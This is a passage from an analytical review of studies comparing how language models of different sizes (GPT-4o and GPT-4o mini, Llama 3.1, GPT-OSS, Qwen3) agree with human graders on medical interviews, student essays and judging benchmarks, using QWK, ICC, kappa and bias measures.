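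If the researchers used the same version throughout, GPT-4o mini's poor agreement with the humans may come partly from marking everyone too high, and subtracting a constant from its marks would improve agreement somewhat. If they used the version that ignores differences in average marks, GPT-4o mini ranked the students' performances differently from the humans, and subtracting a constant would not help. Correlations between the human and model marks would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not report them.

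The same uncertainty affects the agreement between the two human raters. Brügge and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.924 for their raters, using a version that ignores differences between the raters' average marks. If these were the same ratings that gave Jung and colleagues 0.45, the two raters may have ranked the students almost identically and differed mainly in how generously they marked. The human agreement that GPT-4o matched would then have been low because one rater was stricter than the other, and GPT-4o might still be much worse than human raters at ranking students. The two ICCs may also differ for other reasons, such as how the researchers averaged the marks before comparing them.

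### The item on which the models agreed only with each other

The models gave similar marks on item 4, but those marks agreed little with the human ones. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models and the humans understood this criterion differently, and recommend better prompts.

The wording of item 4 supports this explanation. The scale comes from *Assessing clinical reasoning in undergraduate medical students during history taking* (Fürstenberg, Helm and colleagues, 2020), where the item is about "asking specific questions that point to pathophysiologic thinking", meaning questions that reveal a student's reasoning about how a disease produces its symptoms. The prompt instead asks the model to assess whether the student's questions "suggest that specific causes or circumstances lead to certain symptoms". A student who asks whether the pain began after lifting something heavy clearly meets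 the prompt's description, but an expert applying the original item might want more evidence of medical reasoning. If the human raters worked from the original wording, they and the model were marking different things, and a larger model would follow the wrong instruction just as closely.

### How much weight the result can bear

The human benchmark is shaky because it rests on only 21 students and two raters, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Even with more raters, agreement would probably have been imperfect. When Fürstenberg and colleagues tried out the scale, two members of their team reached an ICC of only 0.541 on ten videos, and the team advised training raters before using it.

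Averaging all eight items can also hide marking errors, because Fürstenberg and colleagues found that the items measure three abilities rather than one: focusing questions, creating context and securing information. A model could be too generous on one of these and too strict on another and still end up near the human average, so GPT-4o's average of 3.29 is weaker evidence of human-like marking than it looks.

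If the transcripts are those from Münster, ten of the students had received marks and advice from ChatGPT 3.5 after each conversation, on the same eight criteria and in nearly the same words as the regular prompt. They may have learned to meet the criteria as an OpenAI model applies them, which could have led later OpenAI models to give them higher marks. Human raters also gave these students higher marks than the others by the fourth conversation (3.60 against 3.02), so the benefit of the feedback was not limited to marks from OpenAI models.

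OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count. According to *Mini but Mighty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI described GPT-4o mini as roughly the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At launch, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is therefore almost certainly the larger model, though the two may also differ in training.

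Agreement also depends on the task. *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (2026) also covers medical students taking a patient's history, but uses a checklist of 55 concrete elements instead of eight broad judgements. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each reached a kappa of 0.89 with the human rater, which is close to perfect agreement after correction for chance. Raters have less room to disagree about whether a student covered a particular point, so a larger model has less room to improve agreement.

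### The same two models on essays, exams and code

Other comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini show a smaller advantage for the larger model. In *Educational justice. Reliability and consistency of large language models*, Rony, Tan and Arsovski (2025) had both models mark 26 essays by business students five times each. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which has the same formula as the one given earlier for QWK and so falls when the models' marks differ from the human marks in order, average or spread. GPT-4o came only slightly closer to the human marks, and both models' agreement was "fair", a label for values from 0.21 to 0.40.

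GPT-4o mini was slightly more consistent across the five rounds, with an ICC of about 0.78 compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. The direction of the errors also differed from the medical case, with GPT-4o marking about 2 points too high and GPT-4o mini about 2 points too low. Even when the total marks were stable, the reasons for them could change, because the models sometimes invented or dropped parts of the marking scheme between rounds. For example, GPT-4o gave referencing a maximum of 10 marks in one round and 15 in another.

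Results from a sociology exam were closer to those of Jung and colleagues. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, tested the two models at the same two temperatures on 70 handwritten exams converted to text. Each configuration marked the exams 100 times, and the researchers averaged the results. Both models gave higher marks than the instructors, and GPT-4o mini gave the highest. GPT-4o's marks correlated better with the human marks, but GPT-4o mini was again more consistent from run to run, especially at the lower temperature.

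Olivos and colleagues then added template answers to the prompt. All the correlations rose to 0.80 or more, and GPT-4o's average came close to the instructors', while GPT-4o mini still graded too generously. The template answers thus helped both models and reduced the larger one's advantage. Averaging 100 runs probably makes both models look better than they would in the single run that a busy instructor would use.

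On the programming answers, both models were severe instead of lenient. Jukiewicz found average marks of 0.511 for GPT-4o and 0.515 for GPT-4o mini, against the teachers' 0.726, so the larger model was no less severe. It did agree somewhat better with the teachers, with an ICC of 0.438 compared with 0.365. GPT-4o mini marked 51% of the answers "almost correct", compared with 17% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini also showed spread compression, with a standard deviation of 0.350 against the teachers' 0.391, while GPT-4o's marks were more spread out than the teachers', at 0.455.

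Newer OpenAI models can grade far more harshly. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna marked 56 student projects on a 100-point scale. Sol's marks averaged 48 points below the teaching assistants' and Luna's averaged 41 points below, but both models' marks still correlated with the assistants' marks, at 0.61 for Sol and 0.70 for Luna.

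## Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters marking essays

Llama 3.1 is an unusually clear case of a family in which the largest model was not the best grader. Its models have published parameter counts, unlike the two GPT-4o models. Kucia and colleagues had the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters mark nearly 40,000 student essays. The 70-billion model agreed best with the human marks on all three collections of essays and with both prompts. The 405-billion model came second each time, and its marks were always further below the human average than those of the 70-billion model.

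### The essays and their human marks

The first collection, ASAP 2.0, has 24,728 essays in which American pupils in grades 6 to 10 argue a position based on source texts. Each essay has a single holistic mark, a whole number from 1 to 6. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2025) say in *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* that the collection improves on the older ASAP collection by adding source texts, information about the pupils and a consistent scoring rubric.

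The second collection, ELLIPSE, has 6,482 essays by pupils who were learning English in American schools. In *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues report that at least two trained raters marked each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions (spelling and punctuation). Kappas between the raters ranged from 0.52 to 0.60, and the raters discussed any marks more than a point apart. The team then removed 2,408 essays whose marks looked unreliable in a Rasch analysis, so the remaining marks are probably more reliable than ordinary classroom marks.

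The third collection, DREsS, has marks from 1 to 5 for content, organisation and language. Kucia and colleagues used 1,979 essays by students at a college in South Korea, each marked by the student's own instructor, and 6,508 essays from older collections. Yoo, Han and colleagues (2024), in *DREsS*, took about nine tenths of those older essays from ASAP, so most of the writers are American schoolchildren, and the people who marked their essays were not experts in teaching writing. Kucia and colleagues describe the collection as writing by learners of English that expert raters assessed, which is true of only part of it.

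Yoo and colleagues also rescaled the older marks, many of which originally ran from 0 to 3. A linear conversion to a scale of 1 to 5 turns a 1 into 2.33 and a 2 into 3.67. A grader that scores in half points cannot match either value, so exact agreement means little on this collection.

The problem with the college marks is noise. When Yoo and colleagues had other experts re-mark 227 of these essays, the kappa between the old and new marks was only 0.193. This figure overstates the disagreement, because a plain kappa treats a half-point difference as complete disagreement, but the marks are still noisy.

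A grader can agree with noisy human marks more closely than two human raters agree with each other. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated pairs of raters with random errors. When the errors were large enough to reduce the raters' QWK with each other to 0.48, a grader that scored every essay at its true quality reached 0.80 against the raters' average, because averaging cancels some of the error. Such noise lowers agreement for all graders and can hide a difference between model sizes, but it doesn't easily explain why the 405-billion-parameter model did worse than the 70-billion one on the same essays.

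### Two prompts, three sizes

The short prompt described the model as an expert essay grader, named the traits (or specified a holistic mark) and gave the scale. The long prompt added the full rubric, which describes what an essay needs for each mark. Neither prompt included marked examples.

The table gives QWK, then the mean signed difference from the human marks, in points. For ELLIPSE and DREsS, the figures cover all traits together.

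| Essays and prompt | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, short | 0.373 (−0.66) | 0.533 (−0.39) | 0.496 (−0.62) |
| ASAP 2.0, full rubric | 0.463 (−0.44) | 0.601 (−0.05) | 0.592 (−0.34) |
| ELLIPSE, short | 0.184 (−1.04) | 0.321 (−0.66) | 0.201 (−1.06) |
| ELLIPSE, full rubric | 0.173 (−1.16) | 0.235 (−0.83) | 0.214 (−1.04) |
| DREsS, short | 0.267 (−0.64) | 0.414 (−0.19) | 0.371 (−0.39) |
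| DREsS, full rubric | 0.216 (−0.85) | 0.394 (−0.34) | 0.342 (−0.60) |

QWK rose by 0.14 on average from 8 to 70 billion parameters, then fell by 0.05 on average from 70 to 405 billion, with drops of 0.01 to 0.12. The largest model still agreed with the human marks better than the smallest in all six comparisons. It was also less harsh in five of them, while on ELLIPSE with the short prompt the two were almost equally harsh.

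The 405-billion-parameter model's marks were 0.20 to 0.40 of a point lower than the 70-billion model's in every row. The difference in agreement between the two models was less consistent. On ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric, their QWK differs too little to matter to a school, but the 0.29-point difference in their average marks could matter.

In a March 2026 preprint, Kucia and colleagues took the 70-billion-parameter model's good results as a sign that more capacity brings a model's marks closer to human ones. In the published version, they added that the benefit "does not scale indefinitely", which their table supports.

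They also tested OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters.

| Essays and prompt | GPT-OSS 20 billion | GPT-OSS 120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, short | 0.137 (−1.45) | 0.117 (−1.47) |
| ASAP 2.0, full rubric | 0.261 (−1.11) | 0.299 (−0.68) |
| ELLIPSE, short | 0.078 (−1.39) | 0.070 (−1.57) |
| ELLIPSE, full rubric | 0.078 (−1.27) | 0.100 (−1.49) |
| DREsS, short | 0.123 (−1.11) | 0.091 (−1.33) |
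| DREsS, full rubric | 0.100 (−1.29) | 0.074 (−1.49) |

The larger model had the lower QWK in four of the six comparisons and marked more harshly in five. Both models agreed so poorly with the human marks that most of the differences in QWK between them matter little in practice. But even the smallest Llama model did better than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS in every row, so a buyer choosing between the two families by model size would have picked the worse model.

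### Did the full rubric improve the ranking of essays?

On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric raised the 70-billion model's QWK from 0.533 to 0.601. The model may have become better at telling good essays from bad ones, or its marks may only have moved closer to the human marks in average and spread. Kucia and colleagues did not report correlations, which would distinguish these explanations, but they did report the spread of this model's marks. The correlation can therefore be estimated from the QWK formula given earlier, which Uto also uses.

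The human marks had a spread of 1.01. With the short prompt, the model's marks had a spread of 0.72 and averaged 0.39 below the human marks. The formula multiplies the correlation by

(2 × 1.01 × 0.72) / (1.01² + 0.72² + 0.39²) = 1.454 / 1.691 = 0.860

Dividing the QWK of 0.533 by 0.860 gives a correlation of about 0.62. With the full rubric, the spread was 0.91 and the difference in averages was 0.05, so the multiplier is 0.993 and the correlation is about 0.605. The rubric raised the marks and spread them out, but the ranking of the essays was about as good as before.

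These correlations are approximate because the published figures are averages over two batches of essays. With the short prompt, only 17.4% of the model's marks matched the human mark exactly. If all the model's marks had been whole numbers, the other 82.6% would have missed by at least one point, and the mean absolute error would have been at least 0.83. The reported error is 0.73, so the model must sometimes have given fractions, although the prompt asked for whole marks. The rise in exact agreement to 47.1% with the full rubric may therefore be partly due to the model's use of whole numbers.

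Kucia and colleagues did not report the spread of the 405-billion model's marks, but the formula still sets a lower limit on its correlation. With the full rubric on ASAP 2.0, its marks averaged 0.34 below the human average and its QWK was 0.592, so the correlation must have been at least 0.62, slightly above the 70-billion model's 0.605. The largest model therefore probably ranked the essays at least as well as the 70-billion model and came second on QWK because it marked them too low. Adding 0.34 to each of its marks would have raised its QWK to between 0.62 and 0.64, above the 70-billion model's.

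With the short prompt, the 405-billion model's correlation is at least 0.58 and the 70-billion model's is 0.62, so either model could have ranked the essays better. This lower limit can't be calculated for ELLIPSE and DREsS, because the published figures for the 405-billion model combine several traits.

### Harshness on grammar and spelling

Kucia and colleagues reported trait-level results only for the 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows these results for the short prompt, with approximate correlations calculated as before.

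| Trait | Mean signed difference | Human spread | Model spread | QWK | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.566 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | −0.48 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.414 | 0.55 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.278 | 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | −0.74 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.247 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | −1.05 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.219 | 0.52 |
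| ELLIPSE: grammar | −1.04 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.203 | 0.50 |
| DREsS: language | −0.50 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.458 | 0.56 |
| DREsS: organisation | −0.24 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.393 | 0.42 |
| DREsS: content | +0.18 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.391 | 0.42 |

The model marked grammar and conventions most harshly, giving marks more than a point too low on a five-point scale. The human raters had not been especially generous on those scales. In the Rasch analysis of the initial ELLIPSE essays, all the scales fell between 3.04 for syntax and 3.24 for vocabulary. The gap of nearly a point between cohesion and grammar therefore comes from the model's marks.

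The model's QWK is nearly three times higher for cohesion than for grammar, but the implied correlations are much closer, at 0.58 and 0.50. The model ranked essays reasonably well on grammar but gave nearly all of them too low a mark. For content in DREsS, by contrast, its average mark was close to the human one but its ranking was worse, which Kucia and colleagues attribute to inconsistent scoring. Some of that inconsistency is probably in the human marks, given how little the experts agreed when they marked the college essays again.

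Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model may grade harshly because it focuses on formal correctness, while human raters forgive errors if the message is clear. They also note that the prompts left out the writer's age, schooling and first language, so the model may have judged learners by the standard of an ideal native speaker.

A vague standard is probably not the whole problem, because the full rubric describes each level in detail and still did little to help. The difference from the human marks barely changed for grammar (from −1.04 to −0.95) or conventions (from −1.05 to −1.03), and the rubric lowered the model's marks on the other four ELLIPSE traits. For cohesion, the difference grew from −0.12 to −0.55 and QWK fell from 0.566 to 0.412, while the implied correlation stayed almost the same. Across all nine traits in the two collections, the rubric changed the implied correlation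 by at most 0.06.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits give the model too many competing demands and make it mark more strictly. Yoo and colleagues saw a similar effect with GPT-4o on the Korean college essays, where its QWK for the total mark was 0.304 without rubric explanations and 0.259 with them.

### A narrower range of marks

The 70-billion model's marks were less spread out than the human raters' on every trait and with both prompts. The full rubric narrowed this gap on ASAP 2.0 but widened it for all six traits on ELLIPSE, where the spread of grammar marks fell from 0.54 to 0.37, about half the human figure. Kucia and colleagues published no spreads for the other two Llama sizes, so their results don't show whether the gap shrinks as the model grows.

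OpenAI's models also compress the spread of marks on ASAP 2.0. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (2025), Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues had GPT-4o mark about 5,200 essays from a part of the collection that they had kept private. Their prompt contained an example essay for each mark and stated how often human raters gave that mark. GPT-4o still gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters, fewer 1s, 2s and 5s, and no 6s, although its average mark was close to theirs. The missing 6s matter little by themselves, since the human raters gave a 6 to fewer than 1% of the essays.

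### Marks and essay length

Kucia and colleagues correlated the 70-billion-parameter model's marks with word counts to test the common worry that language models reward length for its own sake.

| Essays | Human marks and length | Model marks and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's marks were less strongly linked to essay length than the human marks were. The researchers concluded that the model follows the content of the rubric more strictly and avoids a human tendency to confuse length with quality. This reading is generous, because longer essays often develop an argument further, and a grader whose marks only partly match the human marks will tend to show a weaker link with anything linked to the human marks, including length.

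By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole drop. If the model's marks were related to length only through what they share with the human marks, their correlation with length would be about 0.71 × 0.61, or 0.43, which is slightly below the actual 0.47. The ASAP 2.0 result is therefore not evidence that the model discounts length. On ELLIPSE, the model's marks correlated more strongly with length than the human marks did.

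### How many essays reveal a bias?

A school that wants to use a grader needs to know how many essays its teachers must mark to detect a systematic error. Kucia and colleagues estimated this by resampling. They started with five essays, drew 10,000 random samples from them with replacement and calculated the average difference between the grader's marks and the human marks in each sample. They repeated this with five more essays each time until the middle 95% of the averages excluded zero.

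For ELLIPSE, the median number of essays needed to detect a bias was five across all five models, both prompts and all six traits, and no combination needed more than 85. ASAP 2.0 had a median of 10, but the 70-billion Llama model with the full rubric needed 515 essays from one batch and 1,460 from the other, because its marks were only 0.05 of a point too low on average. For DREsS, 58 of the 60 combinations showed a bias, with a median of five essays and a maximum of 650. One of the two exceptions was the 70-billion model's content marks, which showed no clear bias even after 6,508 essays.

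The lowest numbers are somewhat optimistic, because resampling five essays tends to produce too narrow an interval, and repeating the test as the sample grows makes a chance result more likely.

Detecting a bias also takes far fewer essays than measuring it precisely. Going by the published figures, the errors in the 70-billion model's grammar marks had a spread of about 0.63. The bias in those marks is more than a point, so a handful of essays is enough to show that the model is too harsh. A school that wanted to correct the marks by adding a constant would need to estimate the bias, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point would take roughly 150 essays.

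### Short essays and small errors

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta. The models graded essays from two tasks in the original ASAP collection and the Korean college essays from DREsS. Because the models differ in much more than size, the comparison provides little direct evidence about the effect of parameter count, but it helps to interpret how Llama 3.1 marks essays.

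No model had a QWK above 0.30 with the human raters on ASAP, where the two humans reached 0.72 with each other. The best result on DREsS was 0.34. Again, the models ranked essays more like the humans did than the low QWK suggests. On the first ASAP task, Llama 3 70B had a QWK of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57, not far below the 0.61 implied for its successor on ASAP 2.0.

Mathew and colleagues then looked at the essays with the largest disagreements. The models gave short, undeveloped essays higher marks than the human raters did, often with a comment that the writer had at least addressed the question. They gave long, well-developed essays lower marks, with comments on small errors. Every essay with the top human mark contained at least one error that grammar-checking software could detect, most often a spelling mistake, so the human raters had evidently overlooked or forgiven these errors.

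Both habits fit the results for Llama 3.1. A grader that marks short essays too generously will show a weaker link between marks and length on ASAP 2.0, where human marks depend heavily on length, and one that penalises small errors will give low marks for grammar and conventions. However, Mathew and colleagues inspected the essays by hand, and they acknowledge that existing collections cannot be used to test whether human raters tolerate errors because the content is good.

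They also found that the models gave higher marks than humans to the worst essays and lower marks to the best, and took this as evidence that the models compress the scale. Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker. An essay with a very low mark will sometimes have had an unusually strict rater, so another person would on average give it a higher mark. Comparing the spread of the model and human marks, as Kucia and colleagues did, is a safer test for compression.

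Newer models did not consistently agree better with human graders. Llama 4 Scout agreed less than Llama 3 70B on both ASAP tasks but more on DREsS. Mathew and colleagues concluded that a general improvement in language ability does not necessarily make a model mark more like a human. The drop in agreement between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B is consistent with that conclusion.

### Why was the largest Llama harsher?

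Kucia and colleagues did not investigate the source of the harshness, but named training data and post-training as possibilities. They also did not explain why the 405-billion-parameter model is harsher than the 70-billion one. Without the larger model's marks for separate traits, we can't tell whether it was stricter on everything or only on grammar and spelling.

Missing information about the writers is a weak explanation for the difference between the three sizes, because all of them had the same prompts. It may not explain much of the general harshness either. Mathew and colleagues told their models which school grade the writer was in, and agreement improved only modestly in some cases and not at all in others.

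Prior exposure to the essays is also unlikely to be the cause. The original ASAP essays and 60% of ELLIPSE were online before Meta released Llama 3.1, so the models' training data may have included some of the human marks. But larger models generally memorise more of their training text, which should have helped the 405-billion-parameter model.

How the researchers ran the largest model is harder to rule out as a cause of its extra harshness. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the 70-billion model, so many users compress it or rely on an outside service. Kucia and colleagues link to Meta's model files and say they used all models as released, but they do not state what hardware or service ran the 405-billion model, or at what numerical precision. If they compressed only that model, some of that harshness could come from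 the compression. Running all three sizes again at the same stated precision would show whether it did.

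## Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four judging tests

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model came first on every collection of essays, but for Qwen3 the effect of size depends on the test. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran the dense Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of answers that people had already judged. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 21.5 points on one set and 6.3 on another, barely changed on the third and fell by 6.5 on the fourth.

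### What each test counts as a right answer

*LLMBar* has 419 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, took 100 pairs from existing collections and designed the other 319 to mislead a grader. In the largest group of misleading pairs, a weak model wrote the right answer and a better writer wrote the wrong one in response to a similar but different instruction, so the wrong answer often reads better. The researchers also discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based graders mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand.

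The reference in LLMBar is the researchers' own label. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the pairs, compared with the 63% and 66% that Zeng and colleagues cite for two collections of ordinary preferences, so the right answer depends much less on taste.

The *PandaLM* pairs come from five older models with about 7 billion parameters each. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) had three specially trained annotators judge every pair on correctness, clarity, conciseness and formality. The team dropped the pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, which cut the set from 2,500 to 1,000. Yang and colleagues also removed the pairs that most annotators had called a tie, which left 894.

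The *Chatbot Arena* sample has 1,997 usable pairs, and the reference is the vote of the visitor who asked the question. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that these votes agree well with expert ratings, but any single vote may reflect one person's taste. The sample seems to contain only votes that named a winner, so blind guessing would score about 50%, compared with 33% for Salinas and colleagues' Arena figures.

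Graders in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) mark one answer at a time. Three experts compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Yang and colleagues used 200 answers to technical questions from this collection and counted how often the grader's mark exactly matched the human label.

### Accuracy at the two ends of the series

The brackets in the table hold 95% intervals, the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well.

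| Test | Qwen3 1.7 billion | Qwen3 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 (0.416–0.511) | 0.678 (0.632–0.721) |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 (0.604–0.646) | 0.688 (0.667–0.708) |
| PandaLM | 0.779 (0.751–0.805) | 0.769 (0.740–0.795) |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 (0.526–0.661) | 0.530 (0.461–0.598) |

On LLMBar, most of the improvement came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where accuracy rose by 15 points to 0.617. The eightfold increase from 4 to 32 billion parameters added another 6 points.

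The smallest model scored slightly below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, on LLMBar. Chance could explain so small a gap, but so could the design of the test, because a grader that favors polished answers will often choose the wrong one.

An independent experiment found nearly the same jump. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on Chat Hard, part of a larger test described in *RewardBench* (2024). Chat Hard consists of the 419 LLMBar pairs plus 37 others. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without written reasoning before the verdict.

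| Qwen3 parameters | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.6% | 60.1% |
| 4 billion | 60.1% | 78.8% |

The figures for answering at once are close to those of Yang and colleagues, so their models probably didn't reason first either. With reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well as the 4-billion model without it. The 4-billion model with reasoning scored 11 points higher than the 32-billion model had in the other experiment, on nearly the same pairs. The prompts differed, so the margin is approximate, but on this kind of test reasoning seems to help at least as much as a large increase in size. Reasoning didn't help the smallest model much.

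Small models also make more formatting mistakes, which can look like poor judgement. When answering immediately on Chat Hard, the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed to give its verdict in the required format on 2.1% of pairs, and the 4-billion-parameter model on 0.3%. These failures account for at most 2 points of a gap of more than 13 points.

The improvement from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters is also relatively easy to attribute to size, because both models were distilled from larger Qwen3 models. The 14 and 32 billion parameter models differ in training method as well as size.

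### Which steps could be chance?

Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next using McNemar's test, which suits two graders that judge the same items. The test uses only the pairs that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the two models were equally good, each should be right on about half of these pairs.

Suppose the larger of two models gets 15 more pairs right (the numbers are invented). If it corrected 20 of the smaller model's mistakes and made 5 new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If it corrected 35 and made 20 new ones, that would happen about 6% of the time. The second result is much weaker evidence that the larger model judges better, despite the same gain in accuracy, because more verdicts changed in both directions.

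The researchers ran 18 such tests, covering three steps between Qwen3 sizes and three between releases of another company's model, on three of the datasets. If none of the steps made a real difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 60% chance of at least one result falling below the usual 5% threshold. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the results from strongest to weakest and setting stricter thresholds. The strongest must fall below 0.05/18, or about 0.3%, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

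After the correction, only the steps from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena remained statistically significant. The Chatbot Arena step was also larger than the 0.4 to 3.2 points by which results varied across random samples of votes.

The other steps showed no statistically significant gain, but that doesn't mean there was none. From 4 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy on LLMBar rose by about 25 pairs out of 419, but over two steps that the researchers tested separately. A direct test between those two models would be significant at the 5% level if they disagreed on fewer than about 150 pairs. Two graders with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 190, but models from one family usually share many errors, which would lower that number. The later gain is therefore probably real, though much smaller than the first.

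PandaLM gives better evidence that size made little difference. If the two accuracies are treated as independent, the change from the smallest to the largest model could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3. This range allows a small benefit but rules out one as large as that on LLMBar.

On the 200 answers from Judge's Verdict, the largest model matched the human label 13 fewer times than the smallest. This sample is too small to show whether agreement fell, because the same calculation gives a range from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 3. The 18 paired tests apparently did not include this dataset. Even if the fall is real, the largest model may be marking more strictly rather than ranking the answers less well.

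### Was there room to improve?

A larger model can't improve agreement much if the smallest one already agrees with human annotators as well as they agree with each other. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing graders and human annotators on the same measure, kappa.

On PandaLM, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.920 and the best grader 0.753, so graders could still improve considerably. MiniMax-M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, did better than Qwen3, with an accuracy of 0.857, and the larger Qwen3 models came no closer to that than the smaller ones. This may be because the annotators had learned a shared standard for conciseness and formality, which a larger model can't infer from a general request to pick the better answer.

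On the slice of Judge's Verdict, agreement between the experts was only 0.562, and the best grader reached 0.620. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.801 between experts over the whole collection, so these technical answers may be unusually hard to mark. With labels this noisy, a better grader may not score higher.

No model led all four tests. GLM-5.1, from another Chinese developer, led LLMBar at 0.900 and Judge's Verdict at 0.680, MiniMax-M2.7 led PandaLM, and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro led the Arena sample at 0.742. Someone who chose a grader based on one test could easily pick the wrong one for another.

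### Position and padding

Yang and colleagues also measured two biases on LLMBar. They swapped the two answers and counted how often the verdict changed, and they added fixed, harmless padding to test whether the grader favored extra length. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs after the swap, and its verbosity bias was 0.547. The four MiniMax models changed their verdicts on 11.7% to 14.7% of pairs, and their verbosity bias was roughly 0.13.

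Position bias does not explain the smallest model's low score. Pairs on which the verdict flips count as half right, so to score 46.3% overall, the model must have been right on only about 45% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. It chose the wrong answer more often than the right one on those pairs, so removing the flips would not have helped.

Jayarao and colleagues measured the same biases in the 4-billion model. On Chat Hard, it changed its verdict on 27% of pairs when it answered at once and on 20% when it reasoned first. The figure for the 1.7-billion model was 32%, which suggests that position bias fell less than accuracy rose, although the prompts and samples differ. When another model had lengthened the worse answer, the 4-billion model kept its verdict in only 59% of cases, or 72% with reasoning.

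Across the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax models, Yang and colleagues found that graders with higher accuracy on LLMBar had lower rates of position flips, in a nearly linear relationship (correlation −0.957). But the result comes from only two model families and one test. If the MiniMax models are more accurate and flip less often than the Qwen3 models, that difference alone will produce a strong correlation, even if size has little effect on flips within Qwen3.

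M2.7, the newest of the four MiniMax models, had the highest flip rate, at 14.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the correlation as an association, and advise randomising the order of answers even for accurate graders.

### Five votes from one model

A cheaper alternative to a larger grader might be to ask a small one several times and take the majority verdict. This works well if the errors are independent and the model is usually right. Suppose the 4-billion Qwen3 model had a 61.7% chance of being right on each LLMBar pair. A majority of five independent votes would then be right 71% of the time. Under the same assumptions, voting would lower the 1.7-billion model's accuracy from 46.3% to about 43.1%, because that model is wrong more than half the time and the majority would be wrong even more often.

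In practice, repeated votes are far from independent. If a model puts 97% of its probability on the wrong answer for a pair, five votes will almost always repeat the mistake. Yang and colleagues collected repeated votes at a temperature of 0.7 and measured the correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0, an error on one vote would not make an error on the next more likely. At 1, the model would always be right on some pairs and always wrong on the rest, so voting would change nothing.

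For Qwen3 on LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972. A formula used in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) converts this into an effective number of votes, where *k* is the number of votes and ρ the correlation of their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Five votes with an error correlation of 0.944 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.944), or about 1.05, independent votes. The MiniMax models' errors were less strongly correlated, at 0.664 to 0.706, so five of their votes are equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4 independent votes.

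The accuracy figures fit this. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, so going from one vote to five gained about eight more correct pairs. Across the models and numbers of votes tested, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM. Allowing for the correlation between votes cut those errors to 0.008 and 0.004.

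Jayarao and colleagues compared voting with reasoning as ways to use extra computation. Combining several verdicts by vote tripled the computation and changed accuracy on Chat Hard from 46.6% to 45.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 61.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Reasoning before giving a verdict raised the two models' starting accuracies by 13.5 and 18.7 points, respectively, and less than doubled the computation.

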